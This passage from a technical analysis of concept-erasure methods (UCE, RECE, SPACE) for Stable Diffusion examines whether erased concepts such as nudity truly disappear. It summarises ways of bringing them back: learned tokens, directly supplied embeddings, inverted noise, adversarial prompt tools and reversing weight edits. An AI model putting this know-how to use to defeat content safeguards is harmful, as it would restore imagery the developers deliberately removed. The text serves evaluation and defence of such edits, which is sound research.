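where $M_0$ is UCE's initial edit. Unless one of these factors happens to be singular, the vector $M_n^{-1} \cdots M_1^{-1} M_0^{-1} c$ brings the concept back exactly. If an exact preimage proves that UCE's erasure is incomplete, it proves the same of RECE after any number of rounds.

Experiments with learned tokens support the same conclusion, although such tokens need not be exact preimages. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, tested UCE and RECE on ten objects and three artistic styles. With ordinary prompts, classifiers recognised the erased concept in 4.4% of UCE's images and 4.0% of RECE's. With learned tokens, the figures were 71.2% and 58.2%.

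Two different vectors brought nudity back in the demonstration, so $c'$ is at most one of several representations of the concept, rather than its actual representation. It also captures no more of the concept than the original word did. When Gong and colleagues generated 60 images from the original model with the prompt "nudity", they counted 89 exposed female body parts and one male. They infer that the derived embedding has the same bias, and an exact preimage must have it, since it reproduces the keys and values of that one word. Erasing $c'$ therefore addresses only what the word "nudity" evoked in Stable Diffusion, which is narrower than what a viewer would call nudity.

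Whether the conclusion follows depends on what counts as erasure, which researchers disagree about. Under a theorem in *TRACE* (2025), a word is "perfectly erased" once its keys and values equal those of a neutral word in every layer. UCE comes close to this standard, since only the fraction $1/(1+s)$ of the target's own keys and values survives. Liu and Zhang (2025) set a much stricter standard in *Erased or Dormant?*, where an edit has not removed a concept if a slightly different prompt and a small change to the weights can bring it back. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues distinguish avoidance, in which a model is steered away from a concept it can still draw, from destruction, in which the model becomes unlikely to draw it. They class UCE as avoidance.

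Zhang, Cheng and colleagues consider a concept erased if, for every target prompt, the probability of an unwanted image stays below some tolerance. Under this definition, an edit can succeed even if some vector still brings the concept back, as long as no prompt comes near that vector. This offers a better defence of RECE than the argument from regeneration. After UCE's edit, the target almost always has an exact preimage, but a developer need worry only if real prompts land near that preimage or near other vectors with the same effect.

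The edit moves each embedding towards the anchor in proportion to its overlap with the target, at least when there is no preserved set, so a prompt can still produce nude images in two ways. Its embeddings may lie so far out in the direction of $c'$ that the edit only brings them back to the target. Or they may overlap so little with the word "nudity" that the edit hardly moves them, although they already led to nude images. The second is probably more common with ordinary prompts. In the I2P test, where few prompts are explicit, Gong and colleagues still counted 186 exposed body parts in images from the UCE model, down from 646. This count is direct evidence of incomplete erasure and does not depend on any derived embedding. But it does not show that erasing $c'$ is the right remedy, because that edit helps with such prompts only to the extent that their embeddings overlap with $c'$.

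### Who can supply the vector

Feeding a vector straight to the U-Net requires control of the program that runs the model, which anyone who downloads an open model has but users of a text-only online service lack. RECE's search also needs the original matrices $W_{\text{old}}$. Anyone with those matrices already has most of the unedited model, and the full unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 is public. The search is therefore useful to a developer checking an edit, but pointless as an attack on this model.

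If a developer releases only an edited model, anyone who knows the erased and preserved concepts, the anchors and the two weights can still recover the original matrices. They can run the public text encoder, compute $M$, and multiply the released matrices by the inverse of $M$. It may even be possible to undo an edit without this information. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, studied methods that change a fact in a language model by adding a rank-one matrix to its weights. They split the edited matrix into components ordered by size and removed the largest ones. This restored the model's original answer for up to 94% of edits in GPT2-XL, about 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% in Qwen2.5.

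UCE's change for a single target also has rank one in each matrix, so the idea might carry over to image generators. But it works because those edits stand out among the largest components. In GPT2-XL, the largest component pointed in almost the same direction as the edit (a similarity of 0.98). UCE replaces one embedding's keys and values with another's, which are probably of similar size, so its change may be much harder to detect.

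A learned token requires less control. In Textual Inversion, a user collects a few pictures of the concept and adjusts the vector of a new token until the model's noise predictions fit those pictures, while the model's weights stay fixed. Pham and colleagues assume an attacker who has the edited weights, example images and moderate computing power. They exclude attackers who retrain the model, because retraining on enough examples would trivially restore a concept. Liu and Zhang do retrain it, using methods that include DreamBooth, which trains a model to generate a new subject from a small set of images. They report that erased concepts often return with substantial visual fidelity. This is weaker evidence that the edited model had kept the concept, since DreamBooth can also add a concept the model never had.

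The same doubt applies to learned tokens, though less strongly. Pham and colleagues checked it by learning tokens for concepts that were probably missing from Stable Diffusion's training data. They also trained two small models on handwritten digits, leaving one digit out of the training data for one of them. In both experiments, Textual Inversion worked significantly worse for concepts that the model had not learned well. A token that brings back a good likeness of an erased concept is therefore fair evidence that the model kept much of its ability to generate that concept.

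Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, found that learned tokens brought erased concepts back more often when they were learned on the edited model than on the original. They erased ten everyday objects, such as airplanes and dogs, and used an object detector to measure how often each one reappeared. With UCE, the object reappeared in 18.5% of images from ordinary typed prompts, 35.7% with tokens learned on the original model, and 90.4% with tokens learned on the edited model. Adding slight noise to the reference pictures before learning tokens on the original model raised their rate to 54.2%. A service that lets users upload their own tokens is exposed to tokens learned on the original model even if it never releases its edited weights.

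Tokens learned on the original model that still work after the edit must already have stood for the object, so the edit missed them. Pham and colleagues also found that tokens learned on edited models work in the original. This fits better with an edit that missed some of the vectors that already stood for the concept than with their interpretation, that erasure remaps the concept. If an edit had moved Van Gogh's style to a vector that used to mean something unrelated, that vector would not produce Van Gogh in the original model. The formula for the exact preimage is consistent with both findings when $t$ is greater than $-1$, because $c'$ is then an exaggerated version of the target, and the original model might well draw the concept from it too.

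Some inputs bypass the text almost entirely. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) proposes testing whether any likely starting noise leads an erased model to generate a good picture of the concept. If the concept is gone, none should. Many erasure methods failed this test. Weng and colleagues obtained such noise by running the generation process backwards on pictures of the erased objects. Starting from this noise with an empty prompt, the UCE model reproduced the object in 94.9% of images. The noise carries much of the original picture, so the figure partly measures copying. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues instead ran the first 5 of 50 steps with the original model and passed the unfinished image to the UCE model, which produced a recognisable example of the concept 42.7% of the time. The rest of the U-Net can evidently still generate the concept once the image has begun to show it. Editing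 the key and value matrices does little to prevent this, because they change only how the U-Net processes text.

Typed prompts are available to everyone and are the most restricted of these inputs. A user can choose only from a fixed vocabulary, and the text encoder determines the vectors that reach the U-Net. The encoder's last step normalises each vector, which keeps its length within a narrow range. Learned tokens can take values that no word has, but they pass through the same encoder, so the length of their output vectors is limited too. Neither input would therefore be able to produce an exact preimage several times as long as the target, and an edit that erases such a preimage might guard against a vector that no user of the text encoder could supply.

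## Why the search is kept to short embeddings

To erase a derived embedding, Gong and colleagues apply UCE's formula again with $c'$ in place of $c$. When they did this with the vector from the plain search, the edited model struggled to produce good images of unrelated concepts. They kept the edit as it was and changed the search, adding a size penalty that favours short vectors:

$$\min_{c'} \sum_i \|W_i^{\text{new}} c' - W_i^{\text{old}} c\|^2 + \lambda \|c'\|^2 .$$

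Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$c' = \Big( \lambda I + \sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\,T} W_i^{\text{new}} \Big)^{-1} \Big( \sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\,T} W_i^{\text{old}} \Big)\, c .$$

This solution differs from the plain one only by the term $\lambda I$, which makes the first matrix positive definite. The search therefore has exactly one solution, even after a singular edit that leaves the target without an exact preimage. One line of the appendix derivation places $\lambda I$ inside the sum over the matrices, which would count it 32 times. The final formula places it outside the sum, as the objective requires.

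### What the theorem proves

The case for the penalty rests on a theorem about the next edit. Let $W^{\text{new1}}$ be a key or value matrix before that edit, $W^{\text{new2}}$ the same matrix afterwards, and $d$ the embedding of an unrelated concept. Theorem 1 states that the change in the concept's keys and values,

$$\|W^{\text{new2}} d - W^{\text{new1}} d\|^2 ,$$

reaches its minimum of zero when $c' = 0$. Gong and colleagues conclude that the closer $c'$ is to zero, the less it affects the model.

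The theorem is true but close to trivial. If $c' = 0$, both brackets in UCE's formula reduce to $A$, so the formula multiplies $A$ by its inverse and leaves the weights unchanged. The model is undamaged only because it hasn't been edited. A developer needs to know what happens with short nonzero vectors, for which the proof gives only an upper bound.

The bound also needs a repair. The appendix omits $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, so the second bracket has no inverse at $c' = 0$ unless the preserved embeddings span all 768 dimensions. The proof then drops that inverse and minimises the remaining factor. Putting $A$ back solves both problems, and for a single target gives

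$$\|W^{\text{new2}} d - W^{\text{new1}} d\| \le \|W^{\text{new1}}\|_F\, \|A^{-1}\|_F\, \|c^* - c'\|\, \|c'\|\, \|d\| .$$

The right-hand side goes to zero with $c'$, so a sufficiently short vector is certain to do little harm. The bound does not show that a shorter vector always does less harm than a longer one, because the actual change can rise while its upper limit falls. Without a preserved set, the change has an exact form:

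$$W^{\text{new2}} - W^{\text{new1}} = \frac{W^{\text{new1}} (c^* - c')\, c'^T}{\lambda_2 + \|c'\|^2} .$$

Shortening the vector makes the edit smaller when $\|c'\|^2$ is far below $\lambda_2$, but can make it larger when $\|c'\|^2$ is far above $\lambda_2$, because the denominator can then fall faster than the numerator. At $\lambda_2 = 0.1$, the turning point is a length of roughly 0.3, while the embeddings of real words are probably more than ten units long.

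The bound has a second minimum at $c' = c^*$, where the edit would redirect the anchor to itself. Gong and colleagues set it aside because someone who receives a model already edited with UCE may not know its anchor. This reason is weak, because the $c^*$ in the bound belongs to the *next* edit, and whoever performs that edit must choose $c^*$. The proof would support a penalty on $\|c' - c^*\|^2$ equally well, and the search with that penalty also has a closed-form solution. The theorem therefore gives no particular reason to prefer vectors near zero to vectors near the anchor.

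### The penalty as ridge regression

Statisticians know the penalised search as ridge regression, which they use when some directions of the input barely affect the output and a plain least-squares fit would give those directions huge coefficients. Stack the edited matrices into one tall matrix $X$. Let $u_k$ be the eigenvectors of $X^T X$ and $\sigma_k^2$ their eigenvalues, so that $X$ stretches a vector along $u_k$ by the factor $\sigma_k$. If the target has an exact preimage $c'_0$, the original outputs equal $X c'_0$, and the solution becomes

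$$c' = \sum_k \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sigma_k^2 + \lambda}\, (u_k^T c'_0)\, u_k .$$

The penalty multiplies each component of the exact preimage by a fraction that is near one where $\sigma_k^2$ is much larger than $\lambda$ and near zero where it is much smaller. The search therefore shrinks the vector most along directions that the edited matrices flatten. Earlier edits caused some of this flattening, and the exact preimage is long in those directions because it has to compensate.

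The two-dimensional example illustrates this when the stacked original matrices are the identity, so that $X$ is the edit $M$ from before. In that case, $\sigma^2$ is 1.83 along $(0.67, 0.74)$ but only 0.0045 along $(0.74, -0.67)$, which is nearly the direction from anchor to target. The exact preimage $(11, -10)$ lies almost entirely along this second direction. A penalty of $\lambda = 0.001$ keeps 82% of the component along that direction, and $\lambda = 0.1$ keeps about 4%.

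The table gives the derived embedding for several values of $\lambda$ and how much of the target's original output each embedding reproduces in the edited model. The last column shows how much the weights would change, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, if the developer then erased that embedding with $\lambda_2 = 0.1$ and the same anchor. By the same measure, UCE's first edit changed the weights by 1.29.

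| $\lambda$ | Derived embedding | Length | Target output reached | Weight change from erasing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (11, −10) | 14.9 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | (9.01, −8.18) | 12.2 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | (0.50, −0.41) | 0.64 | 0.045 | 1.20 |
| 1 | (0.064, −0.029) | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.65 |
| 10 | (0.0084, −0.0007) | 0.008 | 0.0008 | 0.08 |

At $\lambda = 0.1$, the derived embedding brings back less of the target than the original word, which still reaches $1/11$, or about 0.09. Erasing the derived embedding nevertheless changes the weights almost as much as the first edit did. Erasing the long, unpenalised vector hardly changes them.

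These values of $\lambda$ can't be carried over to Stable Diffusion, because the effect of $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the weights. Doubling every weight multiplies $X^T X$ by four, so $\lambda$ would have to be four times as large to have the same effect. The effect also depends on the number of matrices, since the search sums over all 32. If the entries of the original matrices had a typical size of 0.03, for instance, their 25,000 rows would add up to about 22 on the diagonal of $G$, where the example has 1. With $G$ equal to 22 times the identity and $\lambda = 0.1$, the derived embedding in the example would reach half of the target's output instead of a twentieth. Gong and colleagues use 0.1 for nudity and 0.001 for artistic styles. Their penalised vector still produced nude images in the UCE model, so the real penalty is probably much milder than the penalty in the table for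 the same $\lambda$.

### Length is a poor guide to damage

A milder penalty does not explain why erasing the unpenalised vector did so much damage. If the vector stays much longer than the turning point, the formula for a single target suggests that shortening it moderately should increase the weight change, as it does in the first three rows of the table. Gong and colleagues observed a decrease, so something outside the formula must have caused it.

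A preserved set could be part of the explanation, although the paper lists none for nudity. Such a set enlarges $A$, and the turning point comes roughly where $c'^T A^{-1} c' = 1$, so with a large preserved set, shortening would help over a much wider range of lengths. Numerical error is another possible explanation. After several edits, $X^T X$ may be nearly singular, and inverting it can magnify rounding errors into a long vector whose direction is partly arbitrary. Adding $\lambda I$ limits this, because no eigenvalue can then fall below $\lambda$. A simple test would be to run the plain search at higher numerical precision and see whether the damage persists.

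The direction of $c'$ also matters because, as with UCE's first edit, other concepts move according to their overlap with the erased vector. A short vector that overlaps with many ordinary concepts can disturb more of them than a long one that overlaps with few, and the size penalty doesn't measure this overlap.

Other closed-form methods control the direction explicitly. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) introduces CARE, which removes a direction from the value vectors. Rescaling that direction makes no difference to the edit, so a penalty on length would have no effect. CARE instead adjusts the direction using the covariance of the concepts it should retain:

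$$d_j(\gamma) = \Big( \tfrac{1}{M} B_j^T B_j + \gamma I \Big)^{-1} t_j .$$

Here $t_j$ is the raw erasure direction, and the first term in the bracket is the retained covariance ($M$ is a number here, not the edit matrix above). The inverse weakens the parts of $t_j$ along which the retained concepts vary most. The term $\gamma I$ has the same form as RECE's $\lambda I$, but raising $\lambda$ shortens RECE's vector, while raising $\gamma$ reduces the retained concepts' influence until CARE erases along $t_j$ itself.

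Zhang and colleagues found small changes in the preserved concepts even with their double-projection edit. They attribute these changes to positional embeddings, which the text encoder adds to mark each token's position in the prompt, and to the encoder's self-attention, which mixes information between tokens. The vector that reaches the matrices therefore differs slightly from the one the edit protected. UCE has the same problem, and RECE presumably does too, since it uses UCE's formula for every edit.

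### What happened when the penalty varied

Gong and colleagues tested the penalty at values of $\lambda$ that divide the range from 0 to 1 into five parts. For each value, they compared the edited model's images for COCO captions with the original model's, measured the difference between the new and old weights, and counted nude body parts in images generated from the I2P prompts. As $\lambda$ increased, the CLIP score rose, while LPIPS and the weight difference fell.

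This is better evidence for the penalty than the theorem, because it measures damage in the real model at several nonzero settings. But it does not directly test the recommended values, 0.1 and 0.001. If the five parts were equal, the settings were 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on. It also concerns repeated edits for a single concept, and a penalty on each vector does not cap the total effect of many edits. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) followed 100 successive celebrity erasures, with one round of RECE for each. Its measure of interference between edits in the value matrices left the plotted range within the first ten erasures and ended several orders of magnitude higher.

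The count of nude body parts did not rise steadily with $\lambda$, which Gong and colleagues call counterintuitive. A stronger penalty yields a vector that reproduces less of the target, so erasing that vector should leave more nudity behind. They comment that preserving the model's general ability does not always affect the erasure. This restates the result without explaining it, and it fits poorly with their own practice of lowering $\lambda$ for objects that need stronger erasure.

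The two-dimensional example suggests one explanation. Before the second edit, the word still reaches 0.091 of the target's output. Erasing either the exact preimage or the vector found with $\lambda = 0.001$ lowers this to 0.041. Erasing the vector found with $\lambda = 0.1$ lowers it to 0.047, even though that vector is less than a twentieth as long as the exact preimage. How well a derived embedding regenerates the target therefore poorly predicts how much erasing it will remove. The second edit becomes nearly useless only at $\lambda = 1$, where it leaves 0.087.

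Damage to the images could also hide a real trend. At $\lambda = 0$, the model generates worse images of everything, and NudeNet may find fewer body parts partly because fewer bodies are recognisable. That would make the erasure look stronger than it was. Counting recognisable clothed people in the same images would help separate erasure from image damage, but Gong and colleagues report no such count.

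A shorter vector may even be better to erase, because no prompt can produce an exact preimage much longer than a word's embedding. A moderate penalty on length brings the search closer to vectors that prompts do produce, which could make the erasure more useful as well as less damaging. But the penalty pulls vectors towards zero, and no word's embedding lies there either. To find vectors that resemble real embeddings, the search would instead need a penalty on distance from those embeddings.

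## How many rounds are needed, and whether the loop converges

RECE begins with an ordinary UCE edit and then alternates the penalised search with further edits. Gong and colleagues set out the procedure as Algorithm 1. Its inputs are the U-Net, the set $E$ of concepts to erase, the preserved set $P$ and the number of rounds $T$. The program copies the key and value matrices of the unedited model, keeps the copy as $W^{\text{old}}$, and applies UCE to obtain a first $W^{\text{new}}$. It then does the following $T$ times:

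1. For every target $c_i$ in $E$, it computes a derived embedding $c_i'$ from the current $W^{\text{new}}$ with the penalised formula.
2. It collects these vectors in a set $E'$, which starts empty in every round.
3. It applies UCE's formula to $E'$ instead of $E$, and the result becomes the new $W^{\text{new}}$.

The search in every round targets the keys and values that the original model produced for the original word. Because $E'$ starts empty, an edit also has no term for the vectors that earlier rounds erased. UCE's own loop for balancing professions handles this better because it moves each finished profession into the preserved set.

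The algorithm runs for $T$ rounds and stops without testing whether the concept is gone, so the developer has to find a good value of $T$ by other means.

### Which weights each round edits

The third step can be read in two ways. Algorithm 1 uses UCE's formula as the paper first prints it, with $W^{\text{old}}$ on the right-hand side, and never updates $W^{\text{old}}$. Read literally, the algorithm would return to the original weights in each round and erase only the newest derived embeddings. The proof in Appendix B instead multiplies the previous round's weights, and the main text also describes erasing $c'$ "from" the previous round's matrices.

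The literal reading is unlikely because it would give poor results. It would discard UCE's first edit, so the word itself would partly recover. In the two-dimensional example from the earlier sections, with $\lambda = 0.001$, the word would keep 9% of its original target output after UCE, but 45% after one round. With an angle of 60 degrees between target and anchor, and embeddings of realistic length, erasing the exact preimage from the original weights would leave about 14% of the target in the word's output, compared with almost none after UCE. A method that worked this way would probably not have reduced nudity below UCE's level.

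The paper does not establish whether each round edits the latest weights, and only the code that produced the results could confirm this. The calculations below assume that each round does, which fits the proof and the reported results.

### The published settings

The number of rounds and the weight of the size penalty depend on the concept. A note accompanying the edited models on the first author's account (ChaoGong) on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, lists both values. The paper's appendix lists the objects in the last row of the table and the score that excluded them from the loop.

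| Concept | λ | Rounds after UCE |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 0.1 | 3 |
| Eleven unsafe themes, erased together | 0.1 | 2 |
| Artistic styles | 0.001 | 1 |
| Church, garbage truck | 0.001 | 1 |
| English springer, golf ball, parachute | 0.1 | 1 |
| Cassette player, chain saw, French horn, gas pump, tench | none | 0 |

The unsafe themes include nudity, hate, violence, suicide and blood, so each of those two rounds erases eleven derived embeddings at once.

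For objects, Gong and colleagues chose the penalty according to how well UCE had erased each class. After UCE's edit, the classifier still recognised 14.8% of garbage trucks and 8.4% of churches, so they gave these two classes the milder penalty. They gave the stronger one to the springer, golf ball and parachute, which were already below 2%. They made no further edits to the remaining five classes, which had reached zero.

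Stopping the process for the five objects because they scored zero on ordinary prompts is hard to reconcile with the argument for RECE. A French horn almost certainly has an exact preimage in the UCE model, just as nudity does. One difference is that I2P prompts still produced nudity after UCE's edit.

The paper numbers rounds inconsistently. Algorithm 1 counts from one, but the experiment on rounds counts from zero, so "after epoch 2" means after three rounds. The file names in *RECE*, ChaoGong's repository of edited models, also count from zero: the nudity model is `nudity_ep2`, the unsafe-themes model is `unsafe_ep1`, and the style and object models all end in `ep0`. The `ep0` models must include one full round rather than UCE's edit alone, because the paper reports different scores for UCE and RECE on the two artists.

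In the earlier version of the paper, published in the conference proceedings, Gong and colleagues report five rounds for inappropriate concepts and ten for styles. Its table of nudity results is identical to the later version's for every body part, so the two round counts can't both be right for the same model. The later version, the note on Hugging Face and the file names all give three rounds for nudity, so the five was probably a mistake in the text. The difference matters to anyone who repeats the work from the proceedings, because the later version warns against those two extra rounds.

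Computing time doesn't limit the number of rounds. On the same graphics card, UCE took 1.2 seconds and RECE took 3.4. If RECE ran three rounds in that test, as it does for nudity, each round added about 0.7 seconds, and ten rounds would have taken less than ten seconds in total.

### The five-round test

To choose the number of rounds for erasing nudity, Gong and colleagues ran the algorithm for five rounds, epochs 0 to 4. Before erasing the embedding derived in each round, they gave it to the current model in place of a prompt and generated an image. Only the embeddings from epochs 0, 1 and 2 produced nude body parts, so they kept the model from the end of epoch 2. They write that erasing the later, "not so nude" embeddings would harm the model's ability to generate normal images and would not be worth it.

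The image for epoch 3 comes from the model they kept, because the fourth search starts from the model produced by the third edit, so it is a sensible image to check. If the new embedding no longer produces the concept, erasing it will probably remove little of what the developer wants removed, and every edit carries some risk of damaging other images.

But the evidence is thin, because the paper describes only one image per embedding, and diffusion models produce different images from different starting noise. If an embedding produced nudity in half of all images, a single image would show none half the time. Generating twenty or fifty images per embedding and checking them with the same detector as the other tests would have taken a few minutes. The paper also doesn't report an image quality score for each round, so its claim that epochs 4 and 5 of editing (numbers 3 and 4 in the paper's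 count) would do harm rests on the general argument about unnecessary edits.

The test is also weak evidence about inputs that the search did not produce. After RECE's search had stopped turning up nudity, P4D and UnlearnDiff still brought it back with about 65% of the test prompts. Both attacks go through the text encoder, so they relied only on vectors that typed text can produce.

ChaoGong says on Hugging Face that the number of rounds was chosen by validation performance. This broader criterion is better than relying on a few pictures, but ChaoGong does not say which scores counted or how they were weighed. For objects, the paper's appendix mentions accuracy on erased and unerased classes, which it also reports as results. If the same images were used to choose the number of rounds and to report results, the published scores make the method look slightly better than it is, because they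 come from the best of several candidates. A developer erasing a new concept would need to run the final test on prompts that were not used to choose the number of rounds.

A more useful stopping rule would be to test the edited model after each round with attacks that do not use RECE's own search, and to stop when another round no longer lowers their success rate enough to justify the damage to ordinary images. Both can be measured, but doing so would take far longer than the edits themselves.

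### Does an exact preimage remain?

Gong and colleagues say the loop aims for thorough erasure, which suggests that it approaches some end point. The strictest of several possible end points is that no vector can reproduce the target's original keys and values any more.

As an earlier section showed, this almost never happens, because a product of invertible edits is itself invertible. The same would be true if each round restarted from the original weights, because each round would still multiply those weights by a single matrix that is almost always invertible.

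What the rounds can do is move the exact preimage away. In the two-dimensional example, it lies at $(11, -10)$ after UCE's edit. The first search, with $\lambda = 0.001$, returns $(9.01, -8.18)$. Erasing that vector multiplies the matrices by

$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.452 & 0.497 \\ 0.558 & 0.493 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the combined edit becomes

$$M_0 M_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.0411 & 0.0452 \\ 0.9694 & 0.9452 \end{pmatrix}.$$

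Its determinant is about $-0.005$. The vector that this matrix maps to $(1, 0)$ is roughly $(-191, 196)$, which is eighteen times as long as the previous one and on the other side of the anchor.

The example has a target and anchor at right angles, which makes its preimages unusually long from the start. With an angle of 60 degrees, the exact preimage after UCE was only $3c - 2c^*$. Erasing it in full moves the next preimage to about $-39c + 40c^*$, which is 40 times the target's length. The text encoder's outputs fall within a narrow range of lengths, so no prompt produces a vector close to that. A round can therefore make the exact preimage irrelevant to people who type prompts, but someone who can feed vectors directly to the U-Net can still recover the concept as easily as before.

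### When the search comes back empty

In practice, Gong and colleagues use a weaker definition of convergence, in which the loop is finished when the penalised search no longer returns a vector that produces the concept. However, the penalty alone can prevent the search from returning such a vector.

In the second round of the example, the search with $\lambda = 0.001$ returns $(-2.49, 2.60)$, which reaches only 0.015 of the target's output, compared with 0.82 in the first round. The exact preimage still exists at $(-191, 196)$, and the same search with $\lambda = 0.000001$ would reach 0.93, but with $\lambda = 0.001$ the target would seem to be gone in the test with pictures.

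The reason is that a fixed penalty weight $\lambda$ has a stronger effect as the rounds go on. The penalty multiplies each component of the exact preimage by $\sigma^2 / (\sigma^2 + \lambda)$. Before the first round, the smallest $\sigma^2$ is 0.0045, well above the $\lambda$ of 0.001, and the search keeps 82% of that component. The first round's edit flattens the matrices further and lowers the smallest $\sigma^2$ to 0.000013, so the same $\lambda$ now removes almost 99% of the component that matters.

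The same must hold for the real model in epochs 3 and 4, provided that its edits were invertible and rounding errors were small. Without the penalty, the search would have returned an exact preimage and brought nudity back. The pictures without nudity therefore show only that a search with $\lambda = 0.1$ no longer found vectors that produce nudity, not that none existed.

A failed search can still be informative, depending on the length of the vector it returns. For any $\lambda$, ridge regression returns the best match among all vectors of the same length or shorter. If the derived embedding in epoch 3 was as long as a word's embedding, then no single vector of ordinary length could have matched the target's keys and values better, which would be a strong result. If it was much shorter, the search would have left out the region where word embeddings lie, and its failure would mean very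 little. Gong and colleagues don't report the lengths, though the program already computes the vectors and printing their norms would take one line of code.

Even with a vector of the right length, the search for the "best match" counts every difference between the output and the target as an error. In the example, after the first round, the word itself still produces $(0.041, 0.969)$, which contains more of the target than the search's 0.015. But the 0.969 from the anchor raises the word's squared error to 1.86, so the search rejects it. Even the zero vector has a lower error, 1. An image generator may respond differently to such a mixture. It could draw a nude person in a landscape, which a viewer would count as a failure of the erasure. The search also looks for only one vector, while a prompt supplies 77, which together can bring back a concept that none of them would produce alone. This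 may partly explain why the attack tools succeeded against a model on which the search had failed.

### Do the weights settle?

Convergence can also have its ordinary numerical meaning, that each round changes the weights less than the one before until further rounds make no difference. RECE does not guarantee this. For a single target, an edit leaves the weights unchanged only if the derived embedding is zero or equals the anchor. The penalised formula cannot return zero while the combined edit is invertible, and its result would equal the anchor only by coincidence. Barring that coincidence, every further round changes the model, even if nothing is left to erase.

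The changes do not necessarily get smaller with each round either. The table shows three rounds of the example with $\lambda = 0.001$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.1$. UCE's first edit had changed the weights by 1.29, by the measure in the last column.

| Round | Length of the exact preimage before the round | Derived embedding | Target output reached | Weight change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.9 | (9.01, −8.18) | 0.82 | 0.11 |
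| 2 | 273 | (−2.49, 2.60) | 0.015 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1,347 | (−0.58, 0.46) | 0.003 | 1.23 |

The third round finds practically nothing, yet it changes the weights almost as much as UCE did. A fourth would change them by about 2.7. As the exact preimage moves away, the search returns shorter and shorter vectors, and erasing a shorter vector changes the matrices more, until the length reaches about 0.3. To send a short vector to the anchor's output, the matrices have to stretch it a lot, which also stretches the component of every other vector along that direction. By the end of the third round, the anchor, which no term protects here, produces $(0.09, 1.88)$ instead of $(0, 1)$.

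This supports the advice to stop early, for a more specific reason than the paper gives, because embeddings that no longer regenerate the concept can be the most damaging ones to erase. It is unclear how far this applies to Stable Diffusion. In two dimensions, an edit can't avoid affecting the anchor, and a real derived embedding may never get as short as 0.3. Gong and colleagues measured how the total weight change depends on $\lambda$, but did not publish the change for each round, which would answer the question directly.

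The loop's structure also suggests that it won't converge cleanly. The search looks for a vector $c'$ whose output $W^{\text{new}} c'$ is close to the target's original output, and the edit then moves that output away. Each edit solves its own least-squares problem exactly, but the next round has a different problem, with a new vector and new reference weights. No single quantity falls from one round to the next, so there is no basis for a convergence proof.

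### A loop that provably converges

Repeated closed-form steps can converge if they all serve one objective. *Empty SPACE* introduces such a method, SPACE, for Stable Diffusion XL, whose key and value matrices have about 340 million entries, compared with 19 million in the older model. Edits like UCE's tend to lose their effect in the larger model. According to the paper, this happens because information about a concept is spread across many redundant entries, and UCE spreads tiny changes over all of them.

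SPACE keeps UCE's objective, written $\mathcal{L}(W)$, and adds the sum of the absolute values of all matrix entries:

$$\min_W\ \mathcal{L}(W) + \mu \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}| .$$

(The paper writes $\lambda$ for $\mu$, which is unrelated to RECE's size penalty.) The new term drives many entries to exactly zero. It also has a kink at zero, so setting a gradient to zero no longer yields a formula for the answer. SPACE approaches the answer with an established algorithm called FISTA, which repeats two simple operations. It takes a step down the slope of $\mathcal{L}$ from an auxiliary matrix $\theta$, and then shrinks every entry of the result:

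$$W^{(k)} = \mathcal{T}_{\mu\gamma}\!\left(\theta^{(k)} - \gamma \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(k)})\right), \qquad \mathcal{T}_{\alpha}(x) = \operatorname{sgn}(x)\,\max(|x| - \alpha,\, 0).$$

With a threshold $\alpha$ of 0.02, for example, an entry of 0.05 becomes 0.03 and an entry of 0.01 becomes zero. The next auxiliary matrix continues a little way in the direction of the last change,

$$\theta^{(k+1)} = W^{(k)} + \frac{t_k - 1}{t_{k+1}}\left(W^{(k)} - W^{(k-1)}\right), \qquad t_{k+1} = \frac{1 + \sqrt{1 + 4 t_k^2}}{2},$$

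and this momentum speeds up the process. By default, SPACE runs for 1,000 iterations. They are "closed-form" in a looser sense than UCE's edit, since each is a gradient step, but the gradient comes from a short formula and does not require running the U-Net.

The proof of convergence needs two facts. The objective is convex, so it has no false valleys in which the process could get stuck. And the slope of $\mathcal{L}$ cannot change too quickly. Write $m_E$ for the largest eigenvalue of $\sum_{i \in E} c_i c_i^T$, the sum over the targets, and $m_P$ for the same number computed from the preserved set. The slope then changes at most

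$$L = 2\,(m_E + \lambda_1 m_P + \lambda_2)$$

times as fast as $W$. With a step size of $\gamma = 1/L$, the gap between the current value of the objective and its minimum shrinks at least in proportion to $1/k^2$ after $k$ iterations. A thousand iterations therefore reduce the bound on that gap by a factor of about a million. The minimum is also unique, because the $\lambda_2$ term curves the objective upwards in every direction.

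Running SPACE for too long wastes only time, because the extra iterations bring the weights closer to a fixed end point, whereas extra rounds of RECE keep making new edits. But SPACE converges to the best solution only for the embeddings on its list, and it never searches for others that bring the concept back. In the paper's tests, SPACE erased styles from the larger model more strongly than UCE or RECE did, which is some evidence that its objective describes erasure well. The convergence proof is not evidence of this, because it would hold even if the objective described erasure poorly.

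Earlier work on removing information from the internal vectors of language models used both loops and single steps. Iterative null-space projection trains a linear classifier to predict an attribute, such as a person's gender, from the vectors. It projects the vectors onto the directions that the classifier ignores, trains a new classifier on the result, and repeats this until the classifier does no better than guessing. Each projection permanently removes at least one dimension, so the loop must end. LEACE replaces the loop with one step. A linear classifier can do no better than guessing exactly when the attribute has zero covariance with every coordinate of the vectors, and LEACE makes the smallest average change that achieves this. EleutherAI, a research group, publishes code for LEACE that collects the covariances batch by batch and computes the eraser from them. One step is enough because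 LEACE's goal can be written as an equation, which is not true of stopping a U-Net from drawing nudity, since the network's response to its keys and values is far from linear. LEACE's guarantee also covers only vectors from the same population as its data, whereas an attacker on an image generator can choose an unusual one.

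## What the extra rounds gain over a single edit

RECE adds further rounds to UCE's single edit, so UCE serves as the control. Nothing guarantees that these rounds improve the result, so the evidence for them comes from experiments, starting with those Gong and colleagues published in 2024 using Stable Diffusion 1.4.

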